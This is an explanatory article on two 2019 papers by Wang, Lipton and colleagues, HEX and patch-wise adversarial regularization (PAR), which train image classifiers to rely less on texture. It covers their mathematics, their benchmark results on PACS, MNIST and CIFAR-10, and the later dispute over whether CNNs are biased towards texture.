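# Learning to ignore texture: Haohan Wang and Zachary Lipton's two 2019 papers and the ImageNet-Sketch test set

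## Why image classifiers fail on unfamiliar kinds of pictures

An image classifier is a program that labels pictures. It learns from a large set of pictures that people have already labelled, and it can use any pattern that helps predict the label, even one that has nothing to do with the object. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with turtles. A person might tell a sea turtle from a tortoise by the feet or the shell, which is flat on the turtle and domed on the tortoise. But people tend to photograph sea turtles in the sea and tortoises on land, so a classifier can score well by using the background. It may then mislabel a tortoise in the water.

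Such patterns, which predict the label in the training data but do not define the class, are called superficial statistics. Two papers from 2019 propose ways of training a classifier to depend on them less. *Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) introduces HEX, which removes a texture signal from the classifier's output. The second paper introduces patch-wise adversarial regularization (PAR), which penalizes a network when small patches of the image are enough to predict the label. It also introduces ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of about 50,000 black-and-white sketches.

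Haohan Wang, Zachary Lipton and Eric Xing wrote both papers, with Zexue He on the first and Songwei Ge on the second. He was at Beijing Normal University, and the others were at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where Lipton leads the Approximately Correct Machine Intelligence (ACMI) Lab. Neither paper lists the lab as an affiliation, but in the PAR paper's acknowledgements Lipton thanks Salesforce, Facebook and Amazon for supporting his lab's research on deep learning under distribution shift. Wang had earlier published with Xing on sentiment analysis in 2016 and on statistical methods for genetic data in 2017, and the HEX paper draws on both.

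### Shifts, domains and domain labels

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. When the data differ in source or style, researchers say they come from different domains, such as photographs and sketches. The difficulty of the problem depends on what data the method receives during training. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) defines unsupervised domain adaptation as training with labelled images from a source domain and unlabelled images from the target domain. In domain generalization, the method receives nothing from the target domain. Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*, argue that this setting is more useful because people can collect more photographs if they need them, but a particular style of art may not contain enough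 pictures to train on.

Most methods for domain generalization rely on domain labels, which record the domain each training image comes from. These labels let a method compare cues across domains. A cue that predicts "horse" in photographs, paintings and cartoons is more likely to be a real feature of horses than one that works only in photographs. Without labels, a method can't use this comparison to separate the cues that define a class from those that happen to accompany it. Many data sets lack domain labels because they combine material from several sources that nobody recorded. HEX and PAR both work without the labels, but they assume in advance that texture, or local detail more generally, is unreliable. Some assumption is unavoidable because, as the PAR paper acknowledges, the problem has no solution unless something restricts how the training and test data may differ.

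### Receptive fields and the reverse gradient

Both methods act on convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the standard image classifiers of the time. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across the image and records how strongly each filter responds at every position. The next layer does the same to those responses. Each response in the first layer depends on a patch of the image only a few pixels wide, called its receptive field. Responses in later layers combine many neighbouring ones, so their receptive fields are larger. Early layers can detect textures such as fur or brickwork, but only later layers can detect how legs, neck and head are arranged. The last layers convert the resulting responses into a score for each class.

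Training adjusts the network's weights step by step along the gradient, the direction that reduces the error. The reverse gradient technique of Ganin and colleagues turns part of that signal around. They attach a side classifier to the network's internal features and train it to guess whether an image comes from the source or the target domain. Between the features and the side classifier sits a layer that does nothing on the way forward and multiplies the gradient by −1 on the way back. The side classifier improves at its guess while the features change so as to spoil it. For the weights θ of the feature layers, each step is

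θ ← θ − μ (∂L_label/∂θ − λ ∂L_domain/∂θ)

where L_label is the error on the class, L_domain is the side classifier's error, μ is the step size and λ sets how much the second aim counts. The minus sign inside the brackets is the whole trick: with a plus, the network would learn to separate the domains.

The reverse-gradient technique is based on a theorem by Shai Ben-David and co-authors. Leaving aside terms that depend on sample size, the theorem bounds the error on the target domain by the sum of the error on the source domain, a measure of how well a classifier can tell the two domains apart, and the error of the best single classifier for both. Making the domains indistinguishable shrinks the second term but can also enlarge the third, and the PAR paper cites later work showing that the theory does not guarantee success and sometimes guarantees failure. The technique works with any prediction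 target for the side classifier, so it can be used without domain labels. In PAR, the side classifier predicts the object's class from a small patch. The HEX paper compares its main method with two variants that use the reverse gradient.

### The PACS benchmark

Both papers report results on PACS, which Li and colleagues assembled from existing photo and sketch collections and from Google Images. The dataset has seven classes (dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person) in four domains. *Fuse and Attend* (2022) lists 1,670 photos, 2,048 art paintings, 2,344 cartoons and 3,929 sketches, for a total of 9,991 images. Researchers usually train a model on three domains and measure its accuracy on the fourth.

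Li and colleagues built PACS because the older benchmarks had become too easy. On VLCS, which consists entirely of photographs from four collections, a network's accuracy fell by an average of 10.0 percentage points when it was tested on an unseen domain. On PACS it fell by 20.2. They also found that plain training on all the source domains pooled together was hard to beat, and on VLCS it outperformed every earlier specialized method. On PACS the same baseline, built on a network called AlexNet, reached 87.7% when photos were the unseen domain and 54.1% when sketches were. The sketch figure is the better test, because AlexNet had already been trained on photographs from ImageNet, a collection in 1,000 classes, so the photo figure overstates how well the method handles unfamiliar pictures.

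### The evidence in 2019

The belief that networks rely on surface patterns was based partly on an experiment by Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*. They wanted to change an image's statistics while keeping the object easy for people to recognize. They used a Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves, from broad gradations to fine detail. Their radial filter deletes every wave finer than a cutoff, and their random filter deletes each wave with 10% probability, using the same random choice for every image. They trained networks on one version of the data and tested them on all versions.

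On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a 200-layer network trained on unfiltered images got 5.2% of the unfiltered test images wrong and 23.4% of the radially filtered ones. Trained on randomly filtered images, it got 5.9% of the randomly filtered test images wrong and 34.2% of the radially filtered ones, a gap of 28 points. On photographs of house numbers, the gaps stayed below 8 points. A 92-layer network had gaps of about the same size, so the extra depth did not help. Training on all three versions together reduced the CIFAR-10 gap to about 2 points, which Jo and Bengio attributed to familiarity with those particular filters; another filter might produce a new gap. The network trained on radially filtered images, which lack fine detail, still got only 6.4% of the unfiltered images wrong. This result suits HEX and PAR especially well, because it suggests that a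 network can do without fine detail, at least on these small pictures.

Wang and colleagues used the filters to test HEX on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Each image has one of three surface patterns: radial, random or none. Two of the patterns appear in the training images, and the third appears only in the test images. In the easier version, the pattern is unrelated to the digit. In the harder version, digits 0 to 4 have one training pattern and digits 5 to 9 have the other, so the pattern alone rules out half the answers. MNIST is an awkward choice because Jo and Bengio had deliberately left it out, since its images are mostly empty and filtering made the digits hard to recognize. Some errors on patterned MNIST may therefore come from digits that a person could not read either.

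The other support came from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, which the PAR paper cites and the HEX paper does not. They had first tested silhouettes and edge drawings, on which networks did much worse than people, but the networks might have needed texture or might not have been trained on drawings. They then used a technique called style transfer to make 1,280 images, in 16 categories, that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network. AlexNet, which both 2019 papers used for their PACS tests, had the highest shape percentage of the four networks, at 42.9%.

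Geirhos and colleagues also showed that the training data matter. When they repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class, a ResNet-50 trained on the result classified by shape 81% of the time. Their comparison with a network whose receptive field never exceeds 9 by 9 pixels is directly relevant to PAR. On ordinary ImageNet images, that network's top five guesses included the right label 70.0% of the time, against 92.9% for a full ResNet-50. When it was trained and tested on the repainted images, its score was only 10.0%. Tiny patches evidently carry a lot of information about ImageNet labels, so ordinary training does little to make a network use anything larger.

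### How that evidence stands now

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the cue-conflict result on three grounds. The painted-on textures also carry colour and fragments of outline, so a network that gives the "texture" answer may be responding to those instead. The texture covers the background as well as the object, which gives the network more evidence for the texture class than for the shape class. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

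Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time from ordinary images and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 ImageNet pictures in 16 categories and 20 human participants, who this time chose from written class names. They suppressed texture with a smoothing filter that preserves edges. To disrupt global shape, they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the tiles, and they used a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained.

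| | Texture suppressed | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 98% | 97% | 76% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 80% | 83% | 28% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% | 95% |
| CLIP (trained on images with captions) | 95% | 96% | 76% | 98% |

These figures suggest that the standard ResNet-50 depends most on local shape, and that better training removes much of the weakness without any change of architecture. If that is right, HEX addresses a smaller part of the problem than Wang and Lipton supposed. It is harder to say how much of the problem PAR addresses, because the network seems to rely on contours about the size of an object's parts, which are smaller than a whole animal but larger than a 9-pixel patch. In pictures 224 pixels wide, the network coped with the coarser grid's tiles, which are about 75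 pixels wide, but failed with the finer grid's, which are about 37.

The numbers are less comparable than they look, though, because the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape, according to the paper's measurements. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling also creates hard edges between tiles.

Later work has mostly upheld the criticisms of the cue-conflict test. Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, masked the background texture and left the object unchanged. The networks' shape scores rose, as the second criticism predicts. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people often disagreed about what the textures in the original images were. Agreement was 0.29 for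 textures and 0.73 for shapes, where 1 is perfect. Using a new set of 6,000 images that present each cue separately, they measured ResNet-50's preference for texture at 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the older test. The new value may be near one half partly because they chose classes that people and networks recognize well from one cue alone. They also think the rival experiment does not fully account for low-level texture.

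*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct reply to Burgert's experiment, and it reaches the opposite conclusion. Jiang, Luo and colleagues point out that a large loss of accuracy can mean that a classifier relies strongly on a cue, or simply that the edit was more destructive. They therefore estimate how much each edit damages the distinctions between categories. They describe every image by a fixed set of hand-designed features and measure how far apart the classes lie relative to the spread within each class. The damage is the proportional fall in this ratio after the edit. When blurring and warping did equal damage, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy to blurring, which suggests reliance on texture.

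That reversal is also uncertain, because Jiang and colleagues introduced the matching and replaced tile-shuffling with warping at the same time, and either change could have altered the result. Blur also harms shape. In their own check, one of two measures of shape fell to 57% of its original value. The matching also depends on hand-designed features, which may not weigh texture and shape as a person would. The texture hypothesis that motivated HEX and PAR is in dispute again, and the answer depends on how researchers remove a cue and measure what is left. Jo and Bengio's result does not depend on that dispute, because they did not need to separate shape from texture to show that applying a different filter to the same objects multiplied the errors.

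## Projecting a texture signal out of the classifier

HEX measures an image's texture separately and then removes from the class scores whatever that measurement can explain. The measurement therefore has to capture texture but as little as possible about the object. Wang and colleagues based it on the gray-level co-occurrence matrix (GLCM), a technique from 1973.

### Counting pairs of pixels

The GLCM counts how often each pair of gray levels occurs side by side in a chosen direction. Take a tiny image with the rows 0 0 1, 0 1 1 and 1 1 1, where 0 is black and 1 is white. Reading from left to right, each row contains two pairs of neighbours, which gives these counts:

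| | Right pixel is 0 | Right pixel is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Left pixel is 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Left pixel is 1 | 0 | 3 |

The table does not record where the pairs were. Reordering the three rows changes the picture but not the horizontal counts. The GLCM is therefore a poor guide to shape, as HEX requires.

Wang and colleagues chose the GLCM after comparing it with two other classic image descriptors, SURF and LBP. On a mixture of four collections of digits, a classifier using the GLCM identified the collection 95.2% of the time and the digit only 16.4% of the time. With SURF, the figures were 80.9% and 56.3%. LBP detected texture better than the GLCM when the task was to tell apart ten radial filters applied to MNIST, scoring 55% against 49%, but it also identified 71% of the digits, against 22% for the GLCM.

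Gradient training cannot adjust a plain count, so Wang and colleagues built a trainable version, the NGLCM. It first reduces the usual 256 gray levels to 16. For every pixel it then computes the difference from the neighbouring pixel, since a pixel's value and that difference together determine the neighbour's value. It compares the values with 16 adjustable thresholds and the differences with another 16. For a value a and a threshold φ, the comparison gives

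s(a; φ) = min(max(a − φ, 0), 1)

which is 0 below the threshold, 1 once the value exceeds it by at least one, and somewhere in between otherwise. Multiplying each pixel's results for value and difference, and adding up over the image, produces a 16 by 16 matrix. A small network turns this matrix into texture features.

If the thresholds sit just below the gray levels, a pixel passes every threshold below its value, so the matrix's entries are closer to running totals than to the separate counts in a GLCM. The paper's claim that the two match apart from order and scale is therefore not quite right. The discrepancy probably matters little, because Wang and colleagues let the thresholds move freely during training.

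### Subtracting what texture explains

The main network also turns each image into a list of features, and the final layer receives both lists. Replacing one list with zeros shows what the other contributes, so the final layer can produce three sets of class scores:

- F_A uses both lists.
- F_G uses only the texture features.
- F_P uses only the main network's features.

Each set is a matrix with one column per class and one row per image in the minibatch, the group of images that the network processes in a single training step. HEX does not compute the training error from F_A directly. It first transforms it:

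F_L = (I − F_G(F_GᵀF_G)⁻¹F_Gᵀ)F_A

Here I is the identity matrix and ᵀ marks a transpose. The formula is ordinary linear regression. For each class, it finds the weighted sum of texture scores closest to the combined scores and subtracts it from them, leaving the residual F_L. Each column of F_L is orthogonal to every column of F_G, which means that multiplying the two columns entry by entry and adding the products gives zero.

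Suppose there is one class, zebra, and a minibatch of four images. The texture scores are F_G = (1, 1, 0, 0), because the first two images contain stripes, and the combined scores are F_A = (3, 2, 1, 0). The regression weight is (3 + 2)/(1 + 1) = 2.5. HEX subtracts 2.5 from the score of each striped image, which gives F_L = (0.5, −0.5, 1, 0), so the third image now has the highest score.

Whether that is an improvement depends on where the scores came from. Suppose texture contributed (1, 1, 0, 0) to F_A and shape contributed (2, 1, 1, 0). Removing only the texture contribution would subtract 1 point from each striped image. The regression subtracts 2.5, and the extra 1.5 is the average shape score of the two striped images. Real zebras tend to have both stripes and the shape of a zebra, and the regression cannot separate the two, so it also removes valid shape evidence that coincides with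 texture.

Wang and colleagues also tried reversing the gradient. In one variant, ADV, they train F_P to predict the class while making it uninformative about F_G. In another, ADVE, they train a side network to predict the texture features from the main network's features. HEX needs no side network and no extra setting to balance predicting the class against removing texture information.

### What the projection leaves open

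The paper's abstract describes HEX as built on the independence that projection introduces, but projection only makes the outputs orthogonal, which is a weaker property than independence. In the zebra example, F_G and F_L are orthogonal, yet their covariance is −0.125. The residual averages 0 for the striped images and 0.5 for the others, so knowing whether an image is striped still helps predict its score. The published formula does not subtract the mean from each column before the regression. Doing so would give a residual of (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5), which is uncorrelated with the stripes.

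Even zero correlation rules out only a linear relationship. The scores (−1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1) are orthogonal and uncorrelated, although the second list is the first with each number squared. Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2019), in *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, prove that independence and a form of orthogonality are equivalent when both functions are linear, apart from added constants, and the inputs follow a normal distribution. Neither condition holds for a deep network applied to photographs.

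HEX leaves a larger gap after training, when it predicts with F_P and drops both the NGLCM and the projection. If the final layer is linear, F_A equals F_P plus F_G, apart from a constant. The projection cancels F_G, so the training error depends only on the part of F_P orthogonal to the texture scores. Adding any multiple of F_G to F_P would leave that error unchanged. HEX therefore removes the incentive to learn texture, but it does not penalize texture that is already in the main network. Predicting with F_L would keep the projection, but an image's scores would then depend on the other images in its batch.

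The formula also requires a minibatch with more images than there are classes. With fewer images than classes, the matrix F_GᵀF_G has no inverse. With equal numbers, the texture scores can generally reproduce F_A exactly, which leaves nothing to train on. The requirement is easy to meet with the seven classes of PACS, but ImageNet's 1,000 classes would require more than 1,000 images per step. Wang and colleagues describe a workaround that adds a small estimated number to the diagonal of the matrix. It comes from heteroscedastic regression, which gave HEX its name. They found the workaround slow and sensitive to noise, and recommend a larger minibatch instead.

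### Tests on digits and faces

To check that the NGLCM captures only texture, Wang and colleagues trained it to recognize digits from the four collections. They then trained a naive Bayes classifier on its features and another on those of an ordinary layer trained the same way. The classifier identified the digit with an accuracy of 0.161 from the NGLCM features and 0.447 from the ordinary layer's, where chance is 0.1. It identified which collection an image came from with an accuracy of 0.738 from the NGLCM features and 0.686 from the ordinary layer's, where chance is 0.25. At a lower learning rate, the ordinary layer's features gave better accuracy on both tasks, but the NGLCM features still contained little information about the digit. A stronger classifier might have extracted more from the same features.

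The next experiment used pictures of six animated characters with seven facial expressions. Wang and colleagues added seven backgrounds, which they correlated with the expression in the training and validation images but not the test images. As they strengthened the correlation over ten steps, most methods lost accuracy, while HEX and ADV stayed relatively stable. When they replaced the NGLCM with an ordinary layer and kept the projection, accuracy fell faster than with the other methods, which is good evidence that the choice of texture measure matters. They attribute the faster drop to the ordinary layer also learning the expression, which the projection then removes.

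The results on patterned MNIST are more mixed. When the pattern was unrelated to the digit, the version with the ordinary layer did best overall. When the pattern was correlated with the digit, HEX and a version that had the NGLCM but no projection did best. HEX had a clear advantage only in the hardest case, where the randomly filtered images were the unfamiliar ones. The two components evidently help in different circumstances, and sometimes one is unnecessary.

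The researchers rotated 1,000 MNIST digits by 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 or 75 degrees and treated each angle as a domain. HEX averaged 95.8% accuracy on the angle left out of training, compared with 95.3% for CrossGrad, the next best method, and 95.2% for ADV. At 75 degrees, CrossGrad and one other method did better than HEX. The average lead is small, and rotation is an odd test for a method that removes texture. In the earlier comparison of descriptors, the GLCM identified a digit's rotation, out of ten possibilities, only 26.7% of the time.

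### The Office result

Office contains 4,652 images in 31 categories from the web, a digital SLR camera and a webcam, according to *Domain Adaptation for Object recognition*, its makers' download page. The web images come from Amazon. Wang and colleagues trained a small network on SURF features instead of using a convolutional network, then added ordinary GLCM features and the HEX projection. The last column shows the version that also predicts with the projected scores, F_L.

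| Training domains | Test domain | Baseline | HEX | HEX, predicting with F_L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, webcam | SLR | 40.5% | 34.3% | 21.6% |
| SLR, webcam | Amazon | 11.2% | 14.7% | 5.5% |
| Amazon, SLR | Webcam | 40.0% | 37.8% | 15.1% |

HEX improved on the baseline only when Amazon was the unfamiliar domain, which Wang and colleagues see as a good sign. The SLR and webcam pictures have similar backgrounds, so a classifier that uses the background should do well on one after training on the other. A classifier that ignores the background should do worse in those two settings and better on Amazon, where the background is different, and the table shows this pattern.

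But the SLR and webcam pictures also show the same objects, as the paper mentions. A method that discarded useful detail about those objects would lose accuracy in the same two settings. The gain on Amazon is harder to explain that way, but it is only 3.5 points, and the classifier still gets 85% of the images wrong. Predicting with F_L, which applies the projection most fully, also did worse than the baseline on Amazon, where the paper's explanation predicts a gain. The results are compatible with that explanation but are only weak evidence for it. Photographs of the same objects on new backgrounds would be a better test.

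### PACS and the admitted limits

On PACS, HEX came within a tenth of a percentage point of the accuracy of Fusion, which trains a separate AlexNet for each training domain and therefore needs domain labels. Fusion is also about three times the size of HEX.

| Unseen domain | AlexNet | Fusion | HEX | ADV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art painting | 63.3% | 64.1% | 66.8% | 64.9% |
| Cartoon | 63.1% | 66.8% | 69.7% | 69.6% |
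| Photo | 87.7% | 90.2% | 87.9% | 88.2% |
| Sketch | 54.0% | 60.1% | 56.3% | 55.5% |
| Average | 67.0% | 70.3% | 70.2% | 69.5% |

This is the paper's most impressive result, given that HEX received no domain labels. The gain was largest on cartoons, at 6.6 points. It was only 2.3 points on sketches, though they have the least texture and might be expected to benefit most.

Some of the 3.2-point gain over AlexNet may come from the training schedule rather than the projection. Wang and colleagues had difficulty training AlexNet with HEX from the start, so they first fine-tuned it normally for 10 epochs, or passes through the data. Then they froze the lower layers and trained only the top classifier with HEX for another 100 epochs. At that stage, the network could change how it combined its existing features but could not learn new features of shape. The paper reports no run with the same extra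 training but without the projection.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. The NGLCM picks up some information about the object, and HEX slightly lowers accuracy on standard MNIST because it projects that information out. Training everything at once can also lead the NGLCM to learn nothing useful, in which case HEX reduces to the baseline. Training encourages this outcome because the NGLCM's weights are trained through F_L, and the error is often lowest when the projection removes nothing that helps to predict the label. One variant counters this by also training F_G to predict the class. Another remedy is to train the two parts in turn and then freeze some weights. Accuracy also sometimes fluctuates dramatically during training. The researchers kept the model with the highest validation accuracy, which generally did better than competing methods.

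### HEX as a baseline

Later researchers mostly used HEX as a baseline in work on debiasing, which tries to stop a classifier from using a cue that is correlated with the label. Bahng and colleagues gave each MNIST digit its own background colour in 99% to 99.9% of the training images and assigned colours at random in the test. HEX averaged 18.0%, compared with 51.2% for an ordinary network. Bahng's group points out that HEX defines the bias as whatever the NGLCM captures, which does not suit a colour bias. That mismatch alone should have left HEX close to the ordinary network, but HEX averaged only 74.1% even when the colours still matched the digits, where the ordinary network scored 100%. The projection must therefore have removed information about the digits or disrupted training.

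Bahng and colleagues did not include HEX in their ImageNet experiment, which dealt with texture. Their own method, ReBias, keeps the aim of HEX but replaces the NGLCM with a network that has small receptive fields, and orthogonality with a statistical measure that is zero only under full independence. ReBias averaged 62.7% on the coloured digits.

*Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, by Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), gave HEX a fairer test because one of its datasets had a bias they describe as texture. In that dataset, Corrupted CIFAR-10, most images of a class share one type of corruption, such as frost. When 5% of the training images did not follow this pattern, HEX scored 16.0% and an ordinary network scored 39.4%. HEX scored below the ordinary network in all nine settings they tried, across three datasets.

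The choice of settings may explain some of these failures. In *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022) found that most debiasing papers left out how the methods were tuned. Lee and colleagues retested nine methods, including an ordinary network, and chose the settings for all of them by the same rule, which balances validation accuracy on images that follow the bias against accuracy on images that break it. The table shows their results when 1% of training images broke the bias.

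| Dataset | Task | Misleading cue | Ordinary network | HEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Digit | Colour | 49.9% | 39.8% |
| BFFHQ | Age of a face | Gender | 78.1% | 79.7% |
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 64.3% | 76.3% |
| BAR | Human action | Background | 81.4% | 80.6% |

HEX was ahead at all five levels of bias on Waterbirds, though only barely at the mildest, and behind at all five on Colored MNIST. No method won in every case. On BFFHQ, HEX's standing depended on the baseline's score. With 0.5% of training images breaking the bias, and only such images in the test, HEX scored 52.8% in both the 2021 and the 2022 comparison. The ordinary network scored 56.9% in 2021 and 48.8% in 2022, so HEX did worse than it in the first comparison and better in the second.

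Newer methods use similar tools without a fixed measure of texture. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) describes two methods, Roboshot and Ortho-Cali, that use orthogonal projection to remove unwanted information from CLIP's representations of images or text. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026) train a side classifier to detect the misleading cue, and switch off parts of a trained network so that the cue becomes harder to detect. Their method resembles ADV, but it requires a label for the cue on every training image.

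### Letting people edit the examples

HEX depends on a researcher deciding in advance, for the whole dataset, that texture is superficial. The paper's stated aim is to make a model rely more on "the difference that makes a difference". Lipton used almost the same words in the title of a paper later in 2019, *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. In that paper, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) left the decision about what is superficial to crowd workers, whom they asked to edit text until its label changed.

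They argue that "spurious" has no clear meaning in ordinary statistics, where any pattern that predicts the label is as good as another. Borrowing from causal reasoning, they call a feature spurious if changing it would not change whether the label applies. The researchers asked workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews while keeping the text coherent and changing nothing unnecessarily. Whatever the workers left alone then appeared with both labels. For example, "horror" predicted a negative opinion in the original reviews and "romantic" a positive one. Workers had no reason to remove either word, so neither predicted the sentiment once the researchers combined the original and edited reviews.

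A recurrent neural network trained on 1,707 original reviews classified 79.3% of the original test reviews correctly but only 55.7% of the edited ones. Training on both versions raised its accuracy to about 82% on the original reviews and 92% on the edited ones. Models trained on the combined data also did better in nearly all cases on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp texts than models trained on the same number of unedited reviews. Any loss of accuracy on original reviews was usually small. BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text, lost 1.7 points.

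This approach avoids HEX's main difficulty, because nobody has to write a formula for the superficial part, and an editor can treat the same word differently in two reviews. But the places two editors changed in the same review overlapped by only about 25%, so the edits do not identify a single set of words that matter. BERT could also distinguish original from edited reviews 77.3% of the time, so editing leaves traces a model might learn. Editing is slow, at about five minutes per review, and the whole study, which also covered pairs of sentences, cost $10,778. A review can be edited by changing a few words, but it would be harder to change a cat into a dog in a photograph while leaving everything else alone.

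Language models can do some of the editing, at least for text. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, used one to rewrite reviews more freely than Kaushik's workers could, and in some settings the rewritten reviews were better training data than the hand-edited ones.

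## Penalizing what small patches can predict

Unlike HEX, PAR does not need someone to define texture before training begins. Wang and colleagues assume only that a small patch of an image should not be enough to identify the object. Training then finds whatever in those patches predicts the label, whether it is texture, colour or a feature nobody has named.

### One classifier for every patch

After the first convolutional layer, each position in the image has a short list of numbers, one per filter, describing the patch around it. PAR adds a side classifier that predicts the label of the whole image from the list at a single position. It does this at every position with the same weights. The reverse gradient then changes the first layer to make these predictions fail, while the network as a whole still learns to predict the label.

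Write g for the early layer, with weights δ, f for the rest of the network, with weights θ, and h for the side classifier, with weights φ. For an image X with label y and N positions, there are two errors:

L_class = ℓ(f(g(X; δ); θ), y)

L_patch = (1/N) Σ ℓ(h(g(X; δ)ᵢⱼ; φ), y)

Here ℓ is the usual classification error and the sum runs over every position (i, j). Dividing by N keeps the two errors on a similar scale. Training pursues two objectives at once, averaged over the training images:

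- Adjust δ and θ to minimize L_class − λ L_patch.
- Adjust φ to minimize λ L_patch.

The weight λ sets how strongly the penalty counts. At zero, PAR is ordinary training.

Using the same weights at every position saves computation and lets the side classifier detect a predictive pattern wherever it appears. It also preserves information about how patches are arranged. Suppose images have two pixels, class A is black then white, and class B is white then black. A shared classifier that sees one black pixel can do no better than chance, because both classes contain one. The penalty therefore doesn't remove these features, and later layers can still use their order. A separate classifier for the left-hand position would classify every image correctly, and the penalty would push the network to remove the feature that distinguishes the classes.

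The basic side classifier is a single layer with c × k weights and k constants, where c is the number of filters and k is the number of classes. Applying it at every position is the same operation as a 1×1 convolution with c inputs and k outputs. For AlexNet's 96 first-layer filters and the seven classes of PACS, it has 679 parameters.

PAR has some practical advantages over HEX. HEX's NGLCM works on gray levels, while PAR can also penalize colour. PAR has no minimum minibatch size. Its penalty also changes the features the network keeps using after training, whereas HEX drops its projection once training ends.

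### Variants and training schedule

Wang and colleagues tested three variations:

- PAR_M replaces the single layer with a three-layer network, which can detect more complicated patterns in a patch.
- PAR_B replaces the 1×1 convolution with a 3×3 one, so each guess uses a block of nine neighbouring positions.
- PAR_H applies the penalty to the second convolutional layer, whose responses cover larger patches and represent more abstract features.

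In all four versions, the network first trains normally, either until it stops improving or for a fixed number of epochs, and then continues training with the penalty. PAR can therefore start from a network that someone else has already trained.

The method is sensitive to λ. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 100 on patterned MNIST and found that smaller ones tended to work better. They used λ = 1 for their main MNIST results because it was the simplest choice. In later experiments, 1 was too strong unless they also made the learning rate much smaller, and too large a value usually damaged performance within the first few epochs. One likely reason is that L_patch has no upper limit, so the network can keep lowering its objective by making the side classifier more confidently wrong instead of learning the classes.

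### Digits and small photographs

The MNIST test repeats the one in the HEX paper, with two surface patterns in training and a third in the test. PAR trained normally for 50 epochs and with the penalty for another 50, to match the 100 epochs of the other methods. It did better than its competitors in most cases. When the pattern was correlated with the digit, PAR_M did best on unfiltered and radially filtered test images but was almost the worst of the four PAR versions on randomly filtered ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that PAR_M can easily detect and remove the random filter's pattern, but only when that pattern is in the training data.

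For a harder test, they trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and altered only the test images, by removing colour, inverting it or applying one of Jo and Bengio's two filters. The network scored about 92% on the original images. They trained PAR for 250 epochs without its penalty and another 150 with it. They also trained the competing methods for 400 epochs, with carefully selected settings. DANN, the reverse-gradient method of Ganin and colleagues, had the advantage of using the test images, without their labels, during training.

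| Method | Greyscale | Inverted colour | Random filter | Radial filter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 87.7% | 62.8% | 43.0% | 62.4% | 63.9% |
| DANN | 87.3% | 64.3% | 33.4% | 63.3% | 62.0% |
| HEX | 87.6% | 62.4% | 42.5% | 61.9% | 63.6% |
| PAR | 88.1% | 66.2% | 47.0% | 63.8% | 66.3% |
| PAR_B | 87.9% | 65.3% | 40.5% | 63.2% | 64.2% |
| PAR_M | 87.8% | 67.6% | 47.5% | 63.2% | 66.5% |
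| PAR_H | 86.9% | 62.7% | 40.8% | 61.4% | 62.9% |

PAR gained 2.4 points on average, mostly on inverted colours and the random filter, while HEX gained nothing. PAR_H did worse than ordinary training, so penalizing larger patches is not always better. The table doesn't show how much results varied between runs, so the smaller differences are hard to interpret.

The side classifier's accuracy shows the penalty's effect more directly. Before the penalty, it identified the class of an unaltered image from one patch about 20% of the time, where chance is 10%. Afterwards, its accuracy was 15%. On images with altered texture, its accuracy fell from 12% to 10%, but on images with altered colour it rose from 5% to 8%. Both altered-colour scores are below chance, which suggests that the classifier had learned a colour cue that pointed to the wrong class once the colours changed, and that PAR weakened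 this cue.

So PAR removed about half of the side classifier's advantage over guessing. Even that may overstate the effect, because the features were trained against this classifier. A new classifier trained on the finished features might recover more of that advantage.

### PACS and the choice of baseline

On PACS, Wang and colleagues took an AlexNet pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it for 100 epochs. The table includes MetaReg, which uses domain labels to learn how to constrain the classifier.

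| Method | Art painting | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 63.3% | 63.1% | 87.7% | 54.0% | 67.0% |
| HEX | 66.8% | 69.7% | 87.9% | 56.3% | 70.2% |
| PAR | 66.9% | 67.1% | 88.6% | 62.6% | 71.3% |
| PAR_B | 66.3% | 67.8% | 87.2% | 61.8% | 70.8% |
| PAR_M | 65.7% | 68.1% | 88.9% | 61.7% | 71.1% |
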